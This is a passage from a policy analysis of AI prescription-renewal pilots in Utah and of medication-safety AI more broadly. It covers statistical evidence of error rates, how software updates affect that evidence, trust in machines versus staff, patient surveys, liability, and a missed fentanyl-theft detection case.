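Its main argument was that clinicians too often renew prescriptions without a full record. Telehealth doctors may never have met the patient, and doctors covering for a colleague approve refills from a queue with limited review. Utah also lets a pharmacist supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Requiring full records from Doctronic would therefore hold it to a higher standard than some existing services.

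This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that those services are safe. The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Past results matter most in long-term treatment. An emergency refill is also meant to cover a gap, whereas Doctronic's patients may return for several renewals.

The office was also concerned about access, because 22.1% of Utah adults had no primary care provider, according to a 2023 estimate. But the strictest option would still have let these patients use the service after a free appointment. It would have excluded only patients who both declined the appointment and had records Doctronic couldn't obtain, and nobody knows how many there are.

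The office also argued that full records would add little safety because the list already left out drugs that need routine lab monitoring. Later in the same memorandum, however, it proposed requiring current lab results for three drugs on the list, apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and a blood test for anyone taking a fourth, the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. These safeguards are sensible, but they undercut the office's argument about full records.

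Patients on the first three drugs would also have to answer questions about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned procedures. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor, and every patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The office wanted flecainide removed from the list. According to the slides for the board, the state has removed one drug, presumably flecainide.

### Outside evaluators and further pilots

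When the journal commentary appeared in March 2026, the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. It has since begun one, which includes checking the data Doctronic reported. The evaluation matters more than a few more months of the same figures, because the published agreement rates come from the company's own doctors.

On October 5 the state announced more pilots, along with outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two that involve drugs:

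- August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic does. It also screens patients for suicidal thoughts.
- Nolla Health will go further and issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Its app scores photographs of the face taken from five angles and chooses from a short list of drugs that patients apply to the skin.

A third company, Expect Fitness, will use AI to plan physical therapy. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists a pilot by the company Legion and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

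Nolla's agreement sets pass marks, which fixes a weakness in Doctronic's. Two doctors will review every prescription in the first phase. To move on, the app's decisions must match theirs at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who shouldn't receive the drug and whose case must go straight to a doctor. A separate mark for hard stops is sensible because missing one may cause harm, while most disagreements about acne cream are harmless. Meeting that mark proves more if the app handles many such patients.

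### The rule of three

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a system that makes one serious error per 1,000 renewals will usually make none in 250.

Let *p* be the chance of a serious error in each case. If the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

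(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, 250 reviews without a serious error give an upper bound of 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2% on the error rate. At that rate, a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year would make 1,200 serious errors. The real rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show this.

| Reviews without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate |
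|---|---|
| 250 (the size of phase one) | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two together) | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If one serious error occurs, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

Utah's first phase may provide even weaker evidence than the table suggests. If the AI recommends renewal for 72% of 250 patients, with one request each, only 180 cases test whether it renews drugs it shouldn't, and the upper bound rises to 1.7%. If the reviewing doctors also miss half of the serious errors, the bound doubles to 3.3%. The rule also holds only if future patients resemble those in the trial. The first people to try an AI service may be younger or healthier than those who come later, and according to the state's memorandum, nobody knows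 how the service's users differ from other patients.

Testers need fewer cases if they concentrate on dangerous ones. Suppose 1 request in 100 contains a reason not to renew, such as a new interaction, and a serious error is possible only in those requests. A sample of 250 ordinary requests would include only two or three of them. If testers instead prepared 300 dangerous cases and the system caught every one, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 1%. The overall rate of serious errors would then be below 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Reaching the same bound with ordinary requests would take 30,000 cases.

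That shortcut only works for dangers the testers thought of, and only if the prepared cases are as hard to spot as real ones. Nolla should report how many hard stops its app faced, because if there were only ten, the app could catch all of them and still miss up to 26% in the long run.

### Why a clean record proves so little

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of this kind of evidence. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, discussed in the section on shared faults, covers systems such as aircraft controls, which might have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Nobody can test for that directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running side by side, the test would take more than a century.

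In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, the British and Italian computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record tells someone about the future. For separate cases, a simple version of the calculation starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean cases, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

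A system that has handled 250 cases without an error has a 251 ÷ 501 chance, or about 50%, of handling the next 250 without one. Its chance of handling the next 10,000 without an error is only about 2.4%. These figures are too low if there are other reasons to trust the system, such as a similar system's good record, but the confidence then comes mostly from those reasons, which also need checking.

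Prescription renewal doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, because a serious error usually harms one patient and staff may have time to correct it. A national service could review 30,000 renewals, though it would be expensive. A small pilot that reviewed 250 in seven months would need 70 years at the same pace.

The third phase of Doctronic's agreement won't fill the gap quickly. Suppose the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes one serious error in each 10,000. If doctors review 5% of the renewals, they have about a 5% chance each month of seeing that month's error, so it would take them 20 months on average to come across the first one. A fault that affected 1% of renewals would be much easier to find, because about five examples would turn up in the first month's sample. Because random sampling is a poor defence against rare, serious errors, doctors would do better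 to add targeted reviews of blood thinners and other high-risk drugs.

### What an update does to the evidence

The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same. Software companies rarely go 30,000 cases without changing a product, and Doctronic's agreement mentions regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety settings, as well as using patients' outcomes in training. It doesn't require the phases to start again after an update.

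Doctronic will probably change the system in response to the first results. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that doctors thought the AI had sent to them unnecessarily. The state is not pressing for this change and considers overcaution appropriate in a new system. But if the company makes it, the AI will approve renewals that the old version would have sent to a doctor, and the old version's record is least informative about those cases. Michelle Mello, who wrote the journal commentary, warns that a company may face less scrutiny when it changes a product than when it introduces one, according to TechTarget.

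The earlier evidence is still useful after an update. Doctronic could run the new version on every old case and have doctors review any answer that changed. If 5 of 1,250 answers changed, the review would take an afternoon. This would catch many new faults, but not one that affected a type of patient missing from the old cases. The company may also have used the old cases to improve the new version, which would make good results on them weaker evidence. A cautious rule would be to repeat phase one for any change to the underlying model or the approval threshold, and to allow corrections to wording after only a rerun of the old cases.

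### What stands in for testing when the worker is a nurse

In the US, nurses get a licence by completing an approved course, practising under supervision and passing an exam, without having to give 30,000 doses under observation. If a supervisor watched a student give 250 doses without a serious error, the upper bound on the student's serious error rate would be 1.2%, the same as the AI's. It would be inconsistent to reject an AI system solely because of that upper bound.

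The evidence about how a new nurse will perform comes mostly from other nurses. Hospitals have employed people with similar training for generations and know roughly how they fail, and a new nurse is likely to fail in much the same ways. A licence lets a nurse work in a system designed to allow for mistakes, where pharmacists, pumps and colleagues catch some of them. It doesn't prove that the nurse is very reliable, since observers see a wrong dose in about 1% of opportunities for error.

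No such population exists for a language model. Doctors who pass an exam have almost always also learned many things that the exam didn't cover, so the exam can be short. The models described earlier did well on textbook questions about prescribing errors but, in other tests, recommended drugs just after reading that those drugs would not work. An exam score is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a doctor, and assessing a model has to rely more on direct observation.

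Because one fault can affect everyone who uses the system, it makes sense to require more evidence as the number of patients grows, as Utah does to some extent with its phases. But that risk doesn't justify demanding near perfection before the first patient uses it, particularly while a doctor still approves every renewal.

The most useful missing figure is how often clinicians renew a drug they should have stopped. The state acknowledges in its memorandum that little national data exists on how carefully clinicians review each request. If they make a serious error in 1 renewal in 100, an AI system that makes one in 200 renewals would be an improvement, even though it would fail a standard of 1 in 10,000.

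A trial could measure this by randomly assigning requests to the AI or to the ordinary refill process, then having independent doctors judge each decision from the full medical record without knowing which process produced it. With those two error rates, the trial would need about 4,700 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would have nearly four times as many patients as the first two phases of Doctronic's pilot combined, but far fewer than 30,000.

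Utah is considering several longer-term ways to regulate medical AI. One option in its slides resembles a doctor's training, with an FDA evaluation followed by a "digital residency" that the state would monitor. A hospital can learn something about a doctor from a residency partly because the same person goes on to practise. An AI system can change with updates, so the state would have to decide which updates are large enough to require a new residency.

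## Whether a system can be trusted as a nurse or pharmacist is

A licence shows that a nurse once met a standard. Colleagues and patients also expect the nurse, for example, to question a strange order or admit to a wrong dose. Whether a machine can meet those expectations is partly a dispute about what "trust" means and partly a practical question about what happens when the machine is wrong.

### Relying on a machine and trusting a person

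Relying on something means expecting it to work. Trusting someone, in the fuller sense, also means expecting that person to care about the result, answer for it and speak up if something is wrong. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) illustrates the difference with a burglar who has noticed that a homeowner goes out at nine every Monday. The burglar relies on her leaving but doesn't trust her. A patient whose doctor has looked after him for 15 years both relies on and trusts that doctor.

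Hatherley, a philosopher, argues that people can rely on medical AI but can't trust it. One of his reasons is that AI systems have no motives. The philosopher Russell Hardin held that I trust you only if I believe you take my interests into account because they are mine, and Annette Baier and Karen Jones both put goodwill at the centre of trust. On these accounts, nobody can trust an AI system. His other reason is that trusting a clinician gives the clinician an obligation, and the clinician deserves blame for neglecting it. If an AI system's wrong diagnosis leads to a death, blaming the system makes no sense, and people hold the designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician responsible.

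A thermometer has no goodwill either, but the doctor decides what its reading means, so the patient can still trust the doctor's judgement. Hatherley worries that doctors would have to defer to systems that outperform them, and that patients would then depend on a judgement not made by anyone they trust.

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies that some philosophers do think machines can be trusted. Mark Coeckelbergh, for example, holds that calling an artificial agent trustworthy means believing it will do what people expect of it. Mainz concedes that this may be no different from calling it reliable, but he doesn't think that matters, because patients mainly want a system to be accurate and consistent. He compares complaining that it isn't trustworthy to complaining that a vintage sports car doesn't love its owner.

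Mainz also denies that trust by itself creates obligations. In his example, a dying patient trusts his doctor not to tell his wife that a blood transfusion from their daughter would save him. Mainz finds it implausible that this trust gives the doctor a moral duty to keep quiet. He seems right, but a nurse's duty to give the correct dose never depended on the patient's trust, since nurses owe the same care to an unconscious patient, who trusts nobody. Hatherley's contrast therefore still holds in a slightly different form, because nurses have professional duties that software lacks.

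The reply that only reliability matters is convincing when a system's reliability is well known. But a hospital rarely knows how reliable a system is for an unusual patient, and then it depends on a nurse caring enough to stop and ask. Some philosophers define trusting a machine as relying on it with little monitoring. This definition is more useful to a hospital, which can then treat the dispute as a question of how much checking it can safely give up.

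### What trust in staff rests on

Most of the reasons for trusting a nurse or pharmacist have some equivalent in a machine:

| Reason to trust staff | Nearest equivalent in a machine | How good the equivalent is |
|---|---|---|
| Training and exams | Tests on cases, then supervised use | Partial, because a good score reveals less about a model's other abilities |
| A licence that a board can take away | Approval that a regulator can withdraw | Fair, but the threat influences the company, not the software |
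| Knowing their own limits | Confidence that matches accuracy | Poor in the language models tested so far |
| Asking for help | Rules for passing a case to a person | Good for situations that someone anticipated |
| Refusing a bad order | Hard limits, or a model trained to refuse | Very good for extreme doses, uneven for everything else |
| Explaining an error | Logs and reruns of the same case | Often better than memory at showing what happened, but not always why |

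The most important gap is in how well confidence tracks accuracy. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Suppose a model processes 1,000 orders and gets 50 wrong. If its confidence is informative, a pharmacist who checks only the 100 orders with the lowest confidence might find 40 of the errors. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, those 100 orders will include only about five. In the potassium study, every answer came with high confidence, so sorting by confidence would have been useless.

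Escalation rules, which pass difficult cases to a person, partly make up for this. Doctronic's system in Utah escalated more than a quarter of requests. But a rule needs a specific trigger, such as two conflicting doses, whereas a nurse can call a pharmacist because something about a patient seems odd. Nurses don't always act on such suspicions, as Pablo Garcia's overdose showed.

Machines can be better than staff at blocking excessive doses. A hard limit stops such a dose whether a student or the head of the department orders it, whereas junior nurses and language models may defer to senior staff.

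### How people react when a machine errs

People may judge a machine more harshly than a person for similar errors. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments, none of them medical. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model also predicted the students' performance. Depending on their group, participants first saw the results of 15 predictions by the model, by themselves, by both or by neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

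The model was more accurate in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task, and 90% to 97% larger on the task of ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better. Seeing human errors didn't significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on the human.

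Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In one experiment, participants who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They also overestimated people, expecting them to get about 17 right when they got about 2. Participants generally thought the model was better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes but worse at learning from them.

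Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts slightly. A hospital might likewise get pharmacists to accept a system by letting them adjust its proposed doses, though some of their adjustments would make the doses worse.

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) similarly found that people were less likely to use care from an automated provider and would pay less for it, mainly because they worried that a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. This reluctance disappeared when the AI only supported a human's decision or when people were choosing for someone else. The worry has some basis, since one of the most common failures in the NHS study was applying a standard guideline without regard to the patient.

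Researchers have disputed how strong this reluctance is. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of the experiments, which covered skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants rated their preference from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning no preference and higher scores favouring the computer. Whenever the computer had the better record, the average score was above 4, ranging from 4.64 to 5.97. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had claimed only that people prefer a human when all else is equal, not that people always reject AI. In one of their experiments, whether the provider was human mattered most, closely followed by accuracy. But accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and it would presumably have mattered more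 if the range had been wider.

### What patients would accept

Patients' willingness to trust AI depends a good deal on the task. In a June survey of 3,488 US adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), 17% were open to AI handling prescription refills alone, 53% wanted a human to do a final review, and 21% were not open to AI for refills at all. The last phase of Utah's agreement with Doctronic, in which doctors check only a small sample of renewals, would therefore suit a small minority. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a May poll of 1,000 people, found that 62.9% would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines.

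Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) found that 53% of adults thought they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say. In the same survey, 72% considered it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about its use of AI.

People's stated views on AI in health care don't always match how they use it. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% of adults were open to AI in health care, down from 52% in 2024, but 51% had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional.

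A survey can get closer to real choices by making people weigh one feature against another. For Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, 3,000 US adults chose between pairs of imaginary visits about a rash, all of which involved AI. Each feature raised the chance that they would pick a visit by the following amounts:

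| Feature of the visit | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| A clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

The first three figures are relative to an AI that is worse than a general practitioner. Respondents seem to have cared about reliability at least as much as about having a person there, which supports Mainz. But the researchers told them how good the AI was, whereas a real patient has to rely on someone else's claim and often has no figure at all.

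That may be why confidence in medical AI follows confidence in the people who use it. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,039 US adults, 65.8% of whom had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. People who trusted the health system in general had about four times the odds of trusting it to use AI, while knowing more about AI made no detectable difference. In the interview study *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, patients' good experiences with staff also seemed to extend to the technology those staff used. Hatherley deliberately left trust in institutions out of his argument. A patient can rely on a pump while trusting the hospital that chose it, as long as the hospital actually takes responsibility for the pump.

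### Whether a stricter standard is unfair

Dietvorst and colleagues treat it as a mistake to choose a human over a model after seeing the model err. In their experiments it was, because participants could see how large the errors were and lost money by choosing the human. In a hospital, the same reaction may be reasonable, since one wrong dose from a machine can be a sign of many more.

Suppose a hospital believes there is a 1% chance that its new dosing software has a fault that spoils one in ten heparin doses for children. Otherwise, the software gets one dose in 10,000 wrong. If the very first dose is wrong, then

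chance of a fault = (0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 91%

The hospital should stop using the software for these doses immediately. But if the software had given 100 correct heparin doses to children before making one error, the chance that it had such a fault would be only about 0.03%, because a fault that common would almost certainly have appeared earlier.

A strict response to a single error is therefore reasonable when a system is new, has just been updated or is being used for an unfamiliar type of patient. It is harder to justify after a long record on similar cases. The same reasoning could apply to a nurse who has misunderstood a protocol, though fewer patients would usually be at risk.

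Strange errors also justify some extra caution. A manager knows which other doses to check after a nurse misplaces a decimal point, but it is much less clear what else to check after a language model gives three different wrong accounts of the same angina drug, as in the NHS study.

One error is not enough reason to reject a system permanently. Suppose software gets 5 doses in 10,000 wrong, staff get 10 wrong, and the errors are equally serious and equally likely to be caught. Going back to staff would then add 5 wrong doses per 10,000. A fair response would be to pause the system, look for a shared cause, and then compare the two error rates again.

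### Who answers for a machine's overdose

Because a pump can't be sued, a patient's claim has to be against the maker, the hospital or a clinician. In the US, state law mostly governs these claims. A clinician is liable for negligence, which roughly means accepting a dose that a reasonably careful colleague would have questioned. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and may also be liable for choosing or maintaining equipment badly. The maker can be liable for a defective product or an inadequate warning.

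Claims against makers face some obstacles. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. Most devices reach the market by an easier route that gives makers less protection. American courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and in many states a maker can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient.

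The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The maker also remains liable for defects introduced by its own updates. Claims against doctors and hospitals still depend mainly on national law, and in 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI.

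The origin of a medication error affects who is likely to be held responsible. The obvious defendant is the maker if a coding fault makes a pump run ten times too fast, or the hospital if it enters the wrong limit in its drug library. If a language model proposes a tenfold overdose of heparin and a pharmacist approves it, the pharmacist and the hospital are likely to be questioned first, because catching such errors was the pharmacist's job.

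The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this last situation a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

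RaDonda Vaught's conviction partly fits the pattern because the cabinet's search function contributed to her error, but she also missed several clear warnings. The operator isn't always the only one blamed. The first known victim of the Therac-25 sued its manufacturer. Elish's argument rests on a few cases and can't show how common the pattern is, but it gives a pharmacist good reason to be wary of a job approving hundreds of AI-generated orders a day. The hospital could hold the pharmacist responsible for each order without allowing enough time to check it.

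Removing the reviewer could leave a patient harmed by a bad renewal with nobody to hold to account, which is the situation that worries Hatherley. Utah's legal waiver doesn't stop injured patients from suing Doctronic, but the company's terms of service disclaim liability for its system, according to Stanford Law School. Whether patients could hold the company liable may therefore depend on whether a court enforces the disclaimer, which it might refuse to do.

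### Whether anyone hears about the failure

People can be held responsible for a failure only if it is discovered. In the summer of 2025, staff at Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, noticed a nurse anaesthetist slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed. He failed a drug test, and the hospital fired him. He later admitted that since March he had been taking fentanyl, a powerful opioid, left over from operations, and that by June he was using it daily. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* reports this, citing a state nursing board order.

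The hospital had software for detecting such thefts. Sentri7, from the Dutch company Wolters Kluwer, uses AI to compare the drugs that staff take from cabinets with what they record giving to patients. The hospital audited four months of the nurse's records and found about five occasions when Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs, along with other discrepancies it should have flagged.

Nobody has publicly established why. The board's order mentions an "initial learning phase". But a Wolters Kluwer executive, speaking generally, told reporters that the software has no such phase because the company trains it on 9 to 12 months of a new hospital's past data. A pharmacist at Johns Hopkins suggested that this type of software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. Another specialist wondered whether the hospital had used the software incorrectly.

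The earlier evidence for Sentri7 was good but limited. In a 2022 study, the software found all 22 nurses known to have stolen drugs at ten hospitals, between a week and a year and a half faster than people had. The lead researcher worked for the company that then owned the software. By the calculation in the previous section, software that finds all 22 could still miss up to about 13% of thefts. The test also included only thieves who had been caught, and the software may be worse at finding the others.

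The Erlanger case complicates the idea that goodwill makes people more trustworthy than machines. The thief was a licensed professional with a motive that no software has, but his human colleagues stopped him after noticing something that wasn't in the data.

The public learned of the software's apparent failure only because the state released the nurse's disciplinary order. American hospitals don't have to tell anyone that they use such software or that it has malfunctioned, according to CBS News. They must report stolen drugs to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration, but those reports are confidential and need not mention software. About 700 hospitals use the Sentri7 family of programs, though not necessarily the part that detects theft. If several had similar failures, each might think it was the only one, as hospitals with a Therac-25 did.

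In August 2026 ECRI, the patient-safety organization, began to address this gap by letting healthcare providers report risks involving AI through its reporting network, according to Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*. ECRI isn't a regulator and can't compel hospitals to take part, so the network will miss some errors, as voluntary reporting usually does. Staff may not realize that AI contributed to an error, particularly if the AI's output looked ordinary. A report will be much more useful to other hospitals if it includes the input, output and software version, so that they can check whether their own copy makes the same error.
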